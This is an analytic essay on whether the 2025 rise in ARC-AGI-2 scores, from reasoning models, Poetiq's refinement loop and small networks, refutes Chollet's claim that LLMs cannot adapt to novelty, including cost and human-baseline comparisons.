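# Do the 2025 score gains on ARC-AGI-2 refute François Chollet's claim that LLMs cannot adapt to novelty?

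## What Chollet claimed and what would count against it

ARC-AGI is a family of puzzle tests for artificial intelligence. AI researcher François Chollet published the first in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns one grid of a pair into the other, then apply it to a new grid. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that grew out of a prize Chollet launched with the software entrepreneur Mike Knoop, now maintains the tests, runs a yearly competition and tests commercial models itself. A verified score is one measured by the Foundation rather than reported by a developer. ARC-AGI-2, a harder set of puzzles in the same format, came out in March 2025, and ARC-AGI-3, which consists of games, followed in 2026.

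Chollet is also a well-known critic of large language models (LLMs), the neural networks behind products such as ChatGPT, which developers train on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. He held that LLMs retrieve and apply what they have memorised and cannot adapt to new problems, and his main evidence was their very low ARC scores. In 2025, the best verified scores on ARC-AGI-2 rose from a few per cent to above 50%, and people cited the rise against him. Whether it refutes him depends on what he claimed, which varied between his statements.

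### Intelligence as efficiency

Chollet set out his definition of intelligence in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He starts from the observation that skill at a known task is poor evidence of intelligence, because a developer can buy any amount of it, either by building in knowledge of the task or by training on enough examples. What he wants to measure is how efficiently a system turns the knowledge it starts with and the practice it gets into new skill, with extra credit where the practice cases are a poor guide to the test cases. Schematically:

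intelligence = average over tasks of [ value of the task × expected ( skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience) ) ]

Skill is the average score of the procedure the system ends up with. Priors are the share of a good solution that the system contains before it starts the task. Experience is the relevant, new information it takes in while practising, so repetition of something already learned does not count. Generalisation difficulty runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much of the simplest procedure for the practice cases needs rewriting before it works on the test cases. If the procedure needs no rewriting, the difficulty is 0 and the task earns no credit.

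Suppose two systems reach the same skill on the same task, one with priors of 0.1 and the other with priors of 0.9, and both with experience of 0.1. At equal difficulty, the first gets five times the credit, because the divisor is priors plus experience, which is 0.2 for the first system and 1.0 for the second. The paper's final formula widens the gap further because it also discounts difficulty that the system's initial state has already removed.

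Nobody can calculate this formula for a real LLM, because its terms depend on the length of the shortest program that produces a given result, which no general method can compute. The formula is a guide to what a test should hold constant, and ARC is Chollet's attempt at such a test. Its puzzles assume only core knowledge, the notions people acquire in early childhood, such as objects, counting and simple geometry.

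The formula for intelligence in Chollet's 2019 paper has no term for computation, so a very expensive solution doesn't count against a system under that definition. Chollet lists computing, time and energy as things one might add, and the Foundation later required its reports to include cost. He also advises against giving such a test to systems with more built-in knowledge than it assumes, and an LLM has vastly more. Failure despite that extra knowledge is therefore strong evidence against a system, but success is weaker evidence for it because it could come from the knowledge rather than from adaptation.

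### What an ARC-AGI-2 task asks

*ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes a task as starting with two or more demonstration pairs, most often about three, each consisting of an input grid and its correct output grid. Grids are rectangles of up to 30 by 30 cells, and each cell has one of ten values, which people see as colours and an LLM usually receives as digits. The solver is then given a test input and has two attempts to produce the whole output grid, including its height and width. An attempt earns credit only if every cell is correct.

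In an invented example, easier than most real tasks, every input is a black 8 by 8 grid with a few coloured shapes and one grey cell in a top corner.

1. In the first pair the grey cell is at the top left. The shapes are a yellow square of nine cells and a blue bar of two. The output is the yellow square alone, as a 3 by 3 grid.
2. In the second pair the grey cell is at the top right. The shapes are a red bar of four cells and a green bar of two, and the output is the green bar.
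3. In the third pair the grey cell is at the top left again, and the output is again the largest shape.
4. The test input has its grey cell at the top right, with a blue square of four cells, a green bar of five and a red L of three.

The answer is the red L, cut out as a 2 by 2 grid with one black corner. A solver that applies the stock procedure "cut out the largest shape" gets two of the three demonstrations right and then fails the test. To pass the test, it has to notice that the grey cell determines which of two procedures to use, and build a rule that combines them. Each part of the rule is familiar to a small child, but the solver has to work out how the parts combine, and Chollet's thesis is about that step.

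The puzzles come in three groups. Anyone can see and train on the public ones, which include 400 training tasks from ARC-AGI-1 meant to teach the format and the core knowledge. The 120 semi-private tasks are unpublished, but the Foundation has to show them to commercial models during testing, so some risk of leakage remains. Another 120 private tasks are used only in the Foundation's offline competition. Verified scores for commercial models therefore come from the semi-private set.

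### The thesis of 2024

Chollet gave the fullest version of his argument in a June 2024 podcast interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Francois Chollet — Why the biggest AI models can't solve simple puzzles*. He described an LLM as an "interpolative memory" that training fills with a very large number of small programs, such as the steps for solving a familiar type of equation. A prompt selects one of these programs, and the model runs it on the input. Because the memory is continuous, the model can also blend neighbouring programs, and Chollet granted that this gives LLMs some generalisation close to their training data. But he said they could not assemble a new program on the spot.

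His example was the Caesar cipher, which shifts each letter forward a fixed number of places in the alphabet. He said LLMs could handle shifts of three or five, which are common on the internet, but failed at nine, though the algorithm is the same. He gave no figures.

Patel offered the counterexample of Google's Gemini 1.5, which could translate a language with fewer than 200 living speakers when given a grammar book and a dictionary. Chollet replied that the model had presumably found a suitable template in its training data, and that if LLMs really learned so well, they would do well on ARC, whose puzzles are much simpler. The first part is a guess, and Patel complained, with some justification, that Chollet called it interpolation whenever a model coped with something new. The second part relies almost entirely on ARC, so Chollet cannot easily dismiss a large change in ARC scores.

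Chollet said he would change his mind if he saw many cases in which a model adapted on the fly to something truly new relative to its training data. Asked about a model that scored 80% on ARC, he said it would "quite possibly" put the field on track for artificial general intelligence, provided that nobody had trained it on material designed to anticipate the test. He considered it legitimate to give the model a code interpreter, but cheating to generate millions of puzzles until some of them overlapped with the test set.

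Chollet's claim also included an exception. *Francois Chollet on the limitations of LLMs in reasoning* quotes a 2024 statement in which he denies that LLMs can adapt to novelty, "at least until you start doing active inference" or put them in a search loop. He uses "active inference" to mean letting the system change in response to the task, for example by briefly retraining its weights on the demonstration pairs. A search loop generates many candidate solutions and keeps the ones that pass a check.

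Chollet had made this exception by June 2024, before the scores rose. If he had added it afterward, it would carry little weight. He told Patel that month that the researcher Jack Cole had reached strong ARC results with a small LLM by retraining it on each puzzle during the test. Patel put the score at 35%, and Chollet said such a model got 1 or 2% without the retraining. He described the retraining as adding the missing active inference, and said it worked extremely well.

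### The o3 episode

The first big test of the exception came within six months, when OpenAI previewed o3 on 20 December 2024. o3 is a reasoning model, an LLM trained to write out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. Chollet's analysis, ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), reports that o3 scored 75.7% on the semi-private tasks of ARC-AGI-1 with six samples per task, and 87.5% with 1,024. GPT-4o, an LLM that answers directly, had scored 5%.

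The computation was very expensive, but its cost is uncertain because the preview never had a public price. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) estimates $200 and $20,000 per task for the two settings. The Foundation later calculated $26 and $4,560 using o3-pro's token price.

Chollet called the result a genuine breakthrough and wrote that o3 could adapt to tasks it had never encountered. The phrase people most often quote for his thesis, "memorize, fetch, apply", comes from the same post, where it describes the older models that o3 had surpassed. On 6 January 2025, in a remark that the programmer Simon Willison preserved on his blog, Chollet added that passing ARC-AGI-1 shows "non-zero fluid intelligence" but reveals little about how intelligent the system is. Fluid intelligence is the ability to solve unfamiliar kinds of problems, as opposed to using stored skill.

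By the start of 2025, Chollet had conceded that at least one system built on an LLM could adapt. It is less clear how much this concession weakens his earlier view. He had told Patel that he was sceptical of an LLM reaching 80% within a year, and if o3 counts as an LLM, that forecast failed in six months. He explained o3's success as a search through possible chains of reasoning, which would bring it under his exception, but he acknowledged that he was speculating, as OpenAI had not published how the model worked. He had also recommended searching for programs that a computer could run and check, whereas o3 wrote its steps in ordinary language. OpenAI had trained the o3 preview on 75% of the public training set, and the Foundation had no version without that training to compare it with.

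One forecast in the post did hold up. Chollet expected o3 to score below 30% on ARC-AGI-2 even with heavy computation. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that the version of o3 OpenAI released in April 2025 scored 1.9% at low reasoning effort and 2.9% at medium. That is about three of the 120 tasks.

The released version of o3 scored 53% on ARC-AGI-1 at the medium setting and 2.9% on ARC-AGI-2. Because the two tests share a format and assume the same knowledge, the drop suggests that the model had only a limited ability to adapt. The 88% score on ARC-AGI-1 is not a fair baseline, since it came from a different version of o3 that used more computation and was trained directly on ARC.

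### Three readings of the thesis

Chollet sometimes says that LLMs cannot adapt to novelty and sometimes that they do so badly. In a heading in the *Future of AI* chapter of his textbook, *Deep Learning with Python*, he writes that deep learning models "struggle to adapt to novelty". In posts quoted in *LLMs won't lead to AGI*, a forum discussion of the interview, he says that current AI generalises extremely weakly but makes up for it with enormous coverage, which is a claim of degree. The 2019 paper treats intelligence as a matter of degree throughout. His thesis can refer to at least three different claims, and the same score can refute one of them without refuting another.

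On the first reading, Chollet claims that an LLM with fixed weights, answering directly, cannot adapt to novelty. Only a system that works without a long chain of reasoning, retraining on the puzzle or search can refute this, so a reasoning model that scored 90% would not. Chollet's own bar was 80%, which seems too high for a claim that LLMs "cannot" adapt, since a much lower score would refute it if the solved puzzles were really new. A few per cent would not be enough, because Chollet admitted that some ARC-AGI-1 tasks resembled one another or things already online, and blind enumeration of simple programs had once solved up to half of that test. The evidence long favoured him on this reading. The news site The Decoder reports his observation that even GPT-4.5, a far larger model than its predecessors, reached only about 10% on ARC.

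On the second reading, no system built on an LLM can adapt to novelty, whatever anyone adds to it. This is the easiest claim to refute, because it fails if any such system, however expensive and with any amount of surrounding software, solves a fair share of puzzles that neither it nor its developers have seen. By Chollet's own account, o3 had refuted it before ARC-AGI-2 existed. He had disowned the claim by June 2024, so citing the 2025 scores against it does not refute a position he held.

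The third reading is that systems built on LLMs adapt only near what they already know, and less efficiently than people. A headline score is unlikely to settle whether that is true.

For a high score to count against Chollet's claim, it has to come with evidence that the developer had not trained the system on similar puzzles, and with a comparison of what the system and a person each needed to reach that score. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist who studies abstraction, lists similar conditions in *Did OpenAI Just Solve Abstract Reasoning?* She writes that a solver should rely on core knowledge and a handful of demonstrations, without much special training, and preferably with limited computation. A system that met these conditions and matched ordinary people on ARC-AGI-2 would refute the part of the claim about efficiency. Refuting the other part, that LLMs stay near what they already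 know, would also require a good score on unfamiliar kinds of puzzles.

This version is the most interesting of the three and the hardest to test. Developers rarely publish their training data, so outsiders cannot measure how near a puzzle is to what a model was trained on, and a defender of the claim can always call a puzzle "near" once a model solves it. The claim is testable only if someone defines "far" in advance. The most practical way to do that is with a new test in a format that no developer could have prepared for.

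## Which systems raised the scores in 2025 and what in them did the adapting

In June 2025, ARC Prize's *Which AI reasoning model is best* still described ARC-AGI-2 as "completely unsolved". By mid-December, the best systems scored above 50%.

Most of the systems that raised the scores in 2025 were reasoning models that the Foundation tested as their developers sell them. Others were refinement loops, in which outside software has a model propose a solution, checks it against the demonstration pairs and has the model revise it, many times for each puzzle. In *How I got the highest score on ARC-AGI again*, Jeremy Berman describes a loop he built around xAI's Grok 4. The startup Poetiq built another around Google's Gemini 3 Pro.

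| 2025 | System | ARC-AGI-2 score | Cost per task | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| by June | Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic) | 8.6% | $1.93 | verified |
| July | Grok 4 (xAI) | about 16% | – | approximate |
| August | GPT-5 (OpenAI) | about 10% | – | approximate |
| September | Berman's loop on Grok 4 | 29.4% | – | reported by Berman |
| November | GPT-5.1 (OpenAI) | 17.6% | $1.17 | verified |
| November | Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 31.1% | $0.81 | verified |
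| November | Gemini 3 Deep Think (Google) | 45.1% | $77.16 | verified, preview version |
| November | Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic) | 37.6% | $2.20 | verified |
| December | Poetiq's loop on Gemini 3 Pro | 54% | $30.57 | verified |
| December | GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | 52.9% | $1.90 | verified |
| December | GPT-5.2 Pro (OpenAI) | about 54% | – | approximate |

The Foundation's year-end review, ARC Prize (2025), confirms the scores of Gemini 3 Pro, Opus 4.5 and Poetiq. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.2* lists the GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 scores as verified, and Google's *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3* lists the Deep Think score as verified. Kellogg's *Bluesky Thread* (2025) gives the Opus 4 figures. The remaining costs come from *Addendum to ARC-AGI analysis (18 Nov ’25)* (2025) for GPT-5.1, TechTalks' *Beyond raw intelligence* for Deep Think and Poetiq, and *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*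 for GPT-5.2. The three approximate scores are less certain than the rest.

Deep Think's row should also be read with some caution, because notes on ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* describe preview results as unofficial and some costs as provisional estimates based on Gemini 3 Pro's prices. Deep Think had scored higher than Opus 4.5, but in December the Foundation named Opus 4.5 the top verified commercial model, presumably because Deep Think was still a preview.

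Small differences between rows mean little. ARC Prize's policy is to test each system in a single run. If we treat the 120 tasks as a random sample, the standard error for a score near 50% is between four and five percentage points, so we can't tell from these scores whether GPT-5.2 or Poetiq's loop is better. But the rise from under 10% to over 50% is far too large to be noise.

### How a reasoning model works on a puzzle

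By default, the Foundation tests models on ARC-AGI-2 without a harness (software around the model that keeps notes or calls it repeatedly) and does not let them run code. The model has to do all its work in the tokens (words or fragments of words) it writes before answering.

On the invented puzzle with the grey corner cell, a reasoning model might list the shapes in each pair and guess that the rule is "cut out the largest shape". It would then find that the second pair contradicts this, look for another difference between the pairs, and notice the grey cell. The model's weights stay fixed throughout, but each new token depends on all the text before it, so a guess that the model has written down and rejected affects what it tries next.

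In a transcript that Chollet and colleagues reproduce, Claude Opus 4.5 finds that its solution breaks a constraint and writes, "I need to re-examine the box configuration and explore alternative arrangements". They interpret such a chain of reasoning as a program in ordinary language, which the model revises as it goes. They say longer chains leave room for more exploring and checking.

Their main example is an ARC-AGI-1 task on which Gemini 3 Pro used 96 reasoning tokens and Deep Think used 138,000, over 1,400 times as many. They add that models write longer reasoning chains at higher reasoning settings even when a task does not need them, so the length of a chain is a poor guide to how much adapting the task required. Ninety-six tokens is about a short paragraph, which leaves little room for search. Gemini 3 Pro must have found the rule almost at once, but we cannot tell from the token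 count whether it worked the rule out or recognised it.

Deep Think is a less pure case than the other commercial models. Doshi (2025), in *Gemini 3 Deep Think is now available in the Gemini app*, attributes its 45.1% score to "parallel reasoning" that explores several hypotheses at once. Doshi also reports that the score was achieved "with code execution", so Deep Think could run programs, which the default setup does not allow.

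### Poetiq's refinement loop

Poetiq trained no model of its own for the test. Its software manages calls to other companies' models, and the Foundation verified the version that uses Gemini 3 Pro. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025) and TechTalks both describe the procedure. Applied to the grey-cell puzzle, it would go roughly like this:

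1. The software shows the model the demonstration pairs and asks for a program that turns each input into its output. The model writes one that cuts out the largest shape.
2. The software runs the program on the demonstrations. It gets the first and third right but returns the red bar for the second, where the correct output is the green bar.
3. The software sends the error back. The model analyses it and rewrites the program, perhaps so that a grey cell on the right selects the smallest shape.
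4. The cycle repeats until the software judges that the solution is good enough to stop, a step Poetiq calls self-auditing.
5. The software combines the results of several independent runs into the final answers.

The loop raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 31% to 54%, at about 38 times the cost per task. Poetiq reported similar accuracy with Claude Opus 4.5 in place of Gemini, at about $60 per task. TechTalks also reports that the system makes fewer than two requests per problem on average. That figure is hard to reconcile with a 38-fold increase in cost, so it may describe one of Poetiq's cheaper configurations.

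Poetiq first announced results on the public tasks. AIgazine's *Poetiq scores 54% on ARC-AGI-2, beats Alphabet's Gemini 3 Deep Think* gives that score as 61%, while a later company release implies about 59%. The verified score of 54% was five to seven points lower. In late December Poetiq reported 75% on the public tasks with GPT-5.2 at its highest reasoning setting, for under $8 per task. A drop of the same size would put that system at 68 to 70% on the semi-private tasks, but this is only an extrapolation, and the 75% is not comparable with the verified scores in the table.

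### The case against Chollet

The objection predates ARC-AGI-2. In *Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o* (2024), the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt described having GPT-4o write many candidate programs for each ARC-AGI-1 puzzle and using the demonstration pairs to select among them. He then asked what the result meant for Chollet's claims, and whether it still made sense to say that LLMs fail because they are "basically frozen at inference time" (while answering).

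The people who promoted the 2025 scores mostly contradicted Chollet's claim without naming him. Google, advertising its own model, wrote that Deep Think's 45.1% demonstrated "its ability to solve novel challenges", which contradicts the claim as people usually quote it. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was also advertising his company's model when he wrote that Poetiq was "exceeding the human baseline" with GPT-5.2, according to VCAOnline's *Poetiq raises $45.8M for AI meta-system, surpasses top LLMs on industry benchmark*.

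Alberto Romero, an independent writer on AI, made this point more carefully in The Algorithmic Bridge's *Google Gemini 3 Is the Best Model Ever*. He regards most benchmark scores as noise, but he thought a new model doubling or tripling the previous best score on ARC-AGI-2 was very informative, because the test draws on fluid intelligence, where AI models are weak.

Romero also had reservations. Gemini 3 Pro still failed some ARC-AGI-1 tasks that he found easy, and Mike Knoop had noticed that the ARC-AGI-1 tasks Deep Think failed tended to have large grids. Romero connected this with an existing criticism that ARC partly measures how much information a model can keep track of. If that criticism is right, some of the 2025 gain came from keeping track of large grids better, which has little to do with novelty.

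The argument against Chollet is that he designed ARC to test adaptation to new tasks, LLMs now solve half of its harder version, and so LLMs can adapt. Leaving aside what the models had seen in training, its weak point is that Chollet had exempted LLMs inside a search loop from his claim, and it is debatable how many of these systems fall under that exemption.

### Whether the LLM or the search adapts

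Chollet replies that the scores rose because the field adopted what he had said was missing. According to The Decoder, he says that making models larger had stopped helping on tasks like ARC, and that progress resumed once systems began to adapt while working on a problem. Poetiq's co-CEO, Shumeet Baluja, comes close to agreeing. In Pulse 2.0's *Poetiq*, he calls LLMs "impressive databases" and says they are "simply not the best tools for deep reasoning". His company sells software built around LLMs, so he has a reason to play them down.

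The reply works well for Poetiq. Gemini 3 Pro scored 23 points higher with Poetiq's loop than without it, and the loop is a search of the kind Chollet described, in which a computer runs and checks programs.

It works less well for GPT-5.2, which reached about the same score under a policy that by default excludes any outside loop. A reasoning model proposes, tests and rejects rules in its own output. OpenAI trained the model to work this way, but it has no separate search component that could be removed to leave a plain LLM. However, the Foundation controls only its own side of the exchange, so OpenAI could be running extra sampling or checking on its servers, and an outside tester might not know.

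Comparing GPT-5.1 with GPT-5.2 helps to separate the effect of better reasoning from that of more reasoning. The score rose by 35 points in about a month, while the cost per task rose 62%, from $1.17 to $1.90. Willison noted that OpenAI had also raised its price per token by 40%. Adjusting for that suggests that GPT-5.2 used only about 16% more tokens per puzzle. The amount of search hardly changed, so most of the improvement must have come from the quality of what the model wrote, which suggests that the LLM did the adapting. The comparison can't show whether OpenAI made the model better at reasoning in general or at grid puzzles in particular.

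In two cases, a newer model did alone roughly what an older one had needed outside software to do. Berman's loop raised Grok 4's score from about 16% to 29.4% in September, and in November Gemini 3 Pro scored 31.1% without a loop. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 only a few days after Poetiq reached 54%. The Foundation expects this to continue, with developers building general refinement methods into their own services.

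Even Poetiq's loop depends on which rules the LLM proposes, because running a program on the demonstrations can show that it is wrong but not that it is right. In the grey-cell puzzle, the rule "if the grey cell is on the right, cut out the green shape" fits all three demonstrations, as does the correct rule. But it fails the test, where the green shape is a bar of five cells and the answer is the red L. Success therefore depends on the model proposing the more natural rule, or proposing it often enough to win when the software combines the runs. A better model should help, and Poetiq's public score did rise by about 15 points when it switched to GPT-5.2. The company also changed its prompt and code at that point, so the new model may not account for the whole gain.

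Both the LLM and the search loop around it seem to adapt in Poetiq's system, while in a reasoning model the LLM itself seems to do the searching. Chollet can still count a model's own chain of reasoning as a search loop, as he did with o3, but his claim then applies only to LLMs that answer directly, which are not the models people were arguing about.

Chollet and colleagues write that refinement helps only if the underlying model already knows enough about the subject, and that the reasoning of current AI is tied to its knowledge in a way that human reasoning is not. This is close to the third reading, that LLM-based systems adapt only near what they already know. It also means that the refinement loop can't do the adapting alone.

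### Search without an LLM

Two very small networks give an idea of how far adaptation gets without an LLM's knowledge. Neither learned from text.

Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau's Tiny Recursive Model has 7 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), while large LLMs have many billions. It starts with the puzzle, a draft answer and a block of working numbers. It updates the working numbers several times, uses them to improve the draft, and repeats this for up to 16 rounds. Trained only on puzzles, it scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2.

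CompressARC, by Isaac Liao and Albert Gu, has only 76,000 parameters and is not trained before the test. For each puzzle, it starts a new network with random settings and adjusts them to find the shortest description it can of the puzzle's grids. The idea is that grids that follow a rule have shorter descriptions, so a network that compresses them well has probably found the rule and can fill in the missing output. This takes about 20 minutes per puzzle on a single consumer graphics card. CompressARC scored at least 20% on ARC-AGI-1 and 4% on ARC-AGI-2.

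CompressARC cannot be retrieving memorised solutions, because it is not trained on any puzzle other than the one it is solving. Apart from what Liao and Gu built into its structure, its performance comes entirely from adapting to that puzzle. Its 4% is slightly above the 2.9% that o3 scored at medium effort in the spring of 2025, and the Tiny Recursive Model's 8% is close to Claude Opus 4's score. These comparisons are rough, because the networks' scores may come from a different set of tasks, but they suggest that the early LLM scores on ARC-AGI-2 were low enough for a tiny network with no general knowledge to match.

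NVARC, the team that won the Foundation's 2025 competition, falls in between. It scored 24% on the fully private tasks at $0.20 per task. Its system briefly retrained a model on each puzzle's demonstrations, the method Chollet had praised in 2024, and combined it with components based on the Tiny Recursive Model. The team also relied heavily on synthetic training data, which makes its result weaker evidence of adaptation than CompressARC's.

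No system without a large LLM came near 50% in 2025, so most of the difference between 4% and 54% seems to depend on what an LLM learned in training. That could be a general skill at forming and testing rules, or familiarity with puzzles of this type. The scores alone are not enough to tell the two apart.

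## How the systems compare with people on cost and accuracy

In its March 2025 launch post for ARC-AGI-2, before scores rose, the ARC Prize Foundation gave two replies to high scores (ARC Prize, 2025). It argued that intelligence includes efficiency, so every score should be reported with its cost per task. It also pointed out that people had solved every puzzle in the test. Both replies apply regardless of what a model saw in training.

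The first reply is based on the idea that a program with unlimited time could try one rule after another until something fitted, which few people would call intelligent. The Foundation chose cost as its first measure of efficiency because it thought cost was the easiest to compare between people and machines.

The ARC Prize Foundation's yearly competition offered a Grand Prize for scoring 85% within a small computing budget. In its December review, the Foundation judged that reaching that accuracy was now mainly an engineering problem, but that closing the efficiency gap still depended on "science and ideas". Chollet and colleagues repeated this judgement in January 2026.

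### What a solved puzzle costs

Poetiq's loop is a good example of what worried the Foundation. Running Gemini 3 Pro alone on 120 tasks would cost about $97 and solve about 37 of them. Adding the loop would raise the cost to about $3,670 and solve about 65. Each additional task solved would therefore cost roughly $130, compared with about $2.60 for each of the first 37.

GPT-5.2 was a much cheaper way to almost the same score. Compared with Gemini 3 Pro, its additional puzzles cost only about $5 each.

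Dividing the cost per task by the score gives the average cost per solved puzzle, including the money spent on unsolved ones.

| Solver | ARC-AGI-2 score | Cost per task | Cost per solved puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVARC, 2025 competition winner | 24.0% | $0.20 | $0.83 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 31.1% | $0.81 | $2.60 |
| GPT-5.2 | 52.9% | $1.90 | $3.59 |
| Poetiq's loop on Gemini 3 Pro | 54% | $30.57 | $57 |
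| Gemini 3 Deep Think, November 2025 | 45.1% | $77.16 | $171 |
| People, as the Foundation paid them | about 60% | $17 | $17 to $28 |

NVARC's score comes from the private tasks and the other systems' scores from the semi-private ones. The Foundation's benchmark page, *ARC-AGI-2*, puts the expected difference between the two sets at under one percentage point, so the comparison is reasonable. NVARC's low cost is mostly due to the contest rules. Each entry had 12 hours on four graphics cards, or about $50 of computing, to solve 240 tasks, which comes to about $0.21 per task for any team that uses its full allowance.

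The human cost is less certain. The Foundation paid people $115 to $150 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each task they solved, and calculated a cost of $17 per task. The totals in its paper, *ARC-AGI-2*, suggest that this means each task solved. At those rates, 515 sessions cost roughly $100,000 to $119,000 and produced 8,277 correct test grids, or $12 to $14 per grid. A solved task would have cost more than that on average, because about a third of the tasks had more than one test grid. If the $17 instead refers to each task attempted, a solved task cost about $28.

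Most of that money paid participants for showing up. ARC Prize guessed that people could do the tasks for as little as $2 to $5 each. Participants averaged 2.7 minutes per task, so someone earning $20 an hour would cost about $0.90 per task, or $1.50 per solved puzzle at a 60% success rate. Depending on which estimate of human cost is used, GPT-5.2 was either almost five times cheaper than a person or more than twice as expensive.

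In December 2025, GPT-5.2 looked roughly level with people on cost and accuracy, while Poetiq's loop and Deep Think were still much less efficient than people. The Foundation's judgement is easier to defend if it refers only to the Grand Prize, because no system had come near 85% accuracy at $0.20 per task.

### Whether money is the right measure

Chollet's claim goes back to his 2019 definition of intelligence, which takes account of priors and experience. Cost per task includes neither, so it is an odd measure for judging the claim. It covers the expense of running a model while it solves a puzzle, but not the earlier training, in which an LLM takes in far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. It also leaves out a person's upbringing. Prices can also fall for reasons unrelated to intelligence, such as cheaper chips or a developer's wish to attract customers.

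AlexNot, a system that searches for programs and contains no neural network, is an extreme case. Case and Danger report in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* that it scored 13.33% on the public evaluation tasks at $0.000035 per task. That is about $0.0003 per solved puzzle, more than 10,000 times cheaper than GPT-5.2, but it doesn't make AlexNot the more intelligent system. Comparing costs is informative mainly when two systems have similar accuracy, as GPT-5.2 and Poetiq's loop did.

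A measure closer to the 2019 definition would limit a system's training data. *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, by Vakde, describes a small network trained from scratch on only about 1,000 puzzles, which scored 7% on ARC-AGI-2. Vakde excludes LLMs and systems that depend on large amounts of synthetic data, and considers the ARC tests far from solved if the aim is to learn from little data.

By that standard people seem well ahead, since the participants in the Foundation's study had only a short tutorial on the software before they started. But they had decades of experience with shapes, patterns and puzzles, and it is unclear how much of that experience should count as relevant. Comparing them with LLMs requires a figure for how much relevant experience each brings to a puzzle, and nobody has one.

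### What the human score of 100% means

The second reply, that people solve every puzzle, depends on a study described in *ARC-AGI-2*. Between November 2024 and May 2025, 407 people worked alone at computers in a conference room on puzzles that the Foundation was considering for the test. They came from many professions, and nothing they reported about themselves, including programming experience and mathematical background, was clearly related to how well they did. They spent a median of 2.3 minutes on each test grid and got 62% of the grids right. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) gives a longer average time of about 5 minutes per ARC-AGI-2 task, compared with about 30 seconds per ARC-AGI-1 task.

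The Foundation then kept only the puzzles that at least two people had solved within two attempts. At the first screening, solving one test grid was enough, even if the puzzle had several. The human score of 100% follows from this selection and would be the same however badly the average participant had done.

The rule is also fairly easy to satisfy. If nine people try each puzzle, a puzzle that half of all people can solve has a 98% chance of passing, and a puzzle that only one person in nine can solve still has a 26% chance.

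So the 100% is the combined score of a panel whose members solved different puzzles. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, the forum post that gave GPT-5.2's cost, says its author knows of no individual who has scored 100% on the semi-private tasks. An equivalent AI score would have to count a puzzle as solved whenever at least two of nine or ten AI systems solved it.

The Foundation's launch post listed 60% for the average participant directly below the panel's 100%, but people tend to repeat the higher figure. The AI consultancy IntuitionLabs, for example, cites the 100% figure as a reason to think that all current systems fall short of human-level intelligence.

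The panel score shows that each puzzle can be solved by some ordinary people without training, so an AI system's failure on a puzzle can't be explained by the puzzle being impossible. The panel score doesn't show that a system scoring 54% is worse than a typical person.

### Whether AI had passed the average person by December 2025

The forum post *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* argues that AI systems had surpassed the human baseline. It estimates from a chart in the Foundation's paper that about 4.8 people solved each semi-private task. The Foundation had said that nine or ten people tried each task on average, which implies a human success rate of 53% or lower, about what GPT-5.2 and Poetiq's loop had scored. An earlier version, *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed*, had estimated 4.3 solvers per task from the chart and an average success rate of about 48%.

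Both estimates are probably too low. ARC Prize's *Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus for Artificial General Intelligence v2 (ARC-AGI-2)*, the online repository for the public puzzles, gives an average human score of 66% on the 120 public evaluation tasks. The semi-private average should also be about 66%, because the Foundation sorted puzzles into the three evaluation sets so that average human accuracy differed by no more than one point. The figures would agree if about seven people had tried each task instead of nine or ten, and according to the paper, the number varied from 2 to 10.

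The paper also gives an average of 75% when it aggregates the results by task. According to the forum post, easier training puzzles may raise this figure. Without that figure, the plausible range for the average person on the semi-private tasks is about 53% to 66%. Scores of 53% or 54%, with a standard error of four to five points, were close to that range but not clearly above it.

Poetiq later scored 75% with GPT-5.2 on the public tasks, nine points above the human average of 66%. The Decoder called this "well beyond human level performance", but anyone could have trained a model on those tasks.

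The study may also understate what people can do. According to the forum post, participants had a fixed 90 minutes rather than a fixed number of puzzles, so they could earn more by skipping the hard ones. Ten minutes on one difficult puzzle would take as long as about four ordinary ones. The Foundation counted any puzzle a participant viewed for more than five seconds as an attempt, so a quick skip counted as a failure.

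Ambiguous puzzles are another possible reason for the low average. According to the launch post, some tasks are ambiguous on purpose, which is one reason solvers get two attempts. When several answers are equally good, even a perfect solver needs luck. But such puzzles can't be very common, because a system scored 91.25% on the private tasks in 2026. If a perfect solver had only a 50% chance of solving each puzzle in a fifth of the test, it would average 90%.

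The Foundation does not seem to have answered the forum post directly. The closest it has come is changing how the next test judges efficiency. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the baseline moved from the second-best player to the median player, partly because one lucky run could set the standard for everyone else. This change treats the typical person as the fairer comparison, at least for efficiency. The Foundation still describes the new test as 100% solvable by people, under the same rule of at least two solvers.

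### Both gaps in 2026

In early 2026, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 77.1% at $0.96 per task, and an updated Gemini 3 Deep Think scored 84.6% at $13.62. IntuitionLabs also lists 83.3% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro. All three scores are higher than every estimate of the human average, including the 75%, so the dispute over that average doesn't affect the comparison with these systems. Gemini 3.1 Pro cost about $1.25 per solved puzzle, slightly less than the $1.50 for a person earning $20 an hour.

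The hardest puzzles were still expensive to solve. Deep Think scored 7.5 points more than Gemini 3.1 Pro, at a cost of about $170 for each additional puzzle solved. However, Deep Think's average cost per solved puzzle had fallen from $171 in November to about $16.

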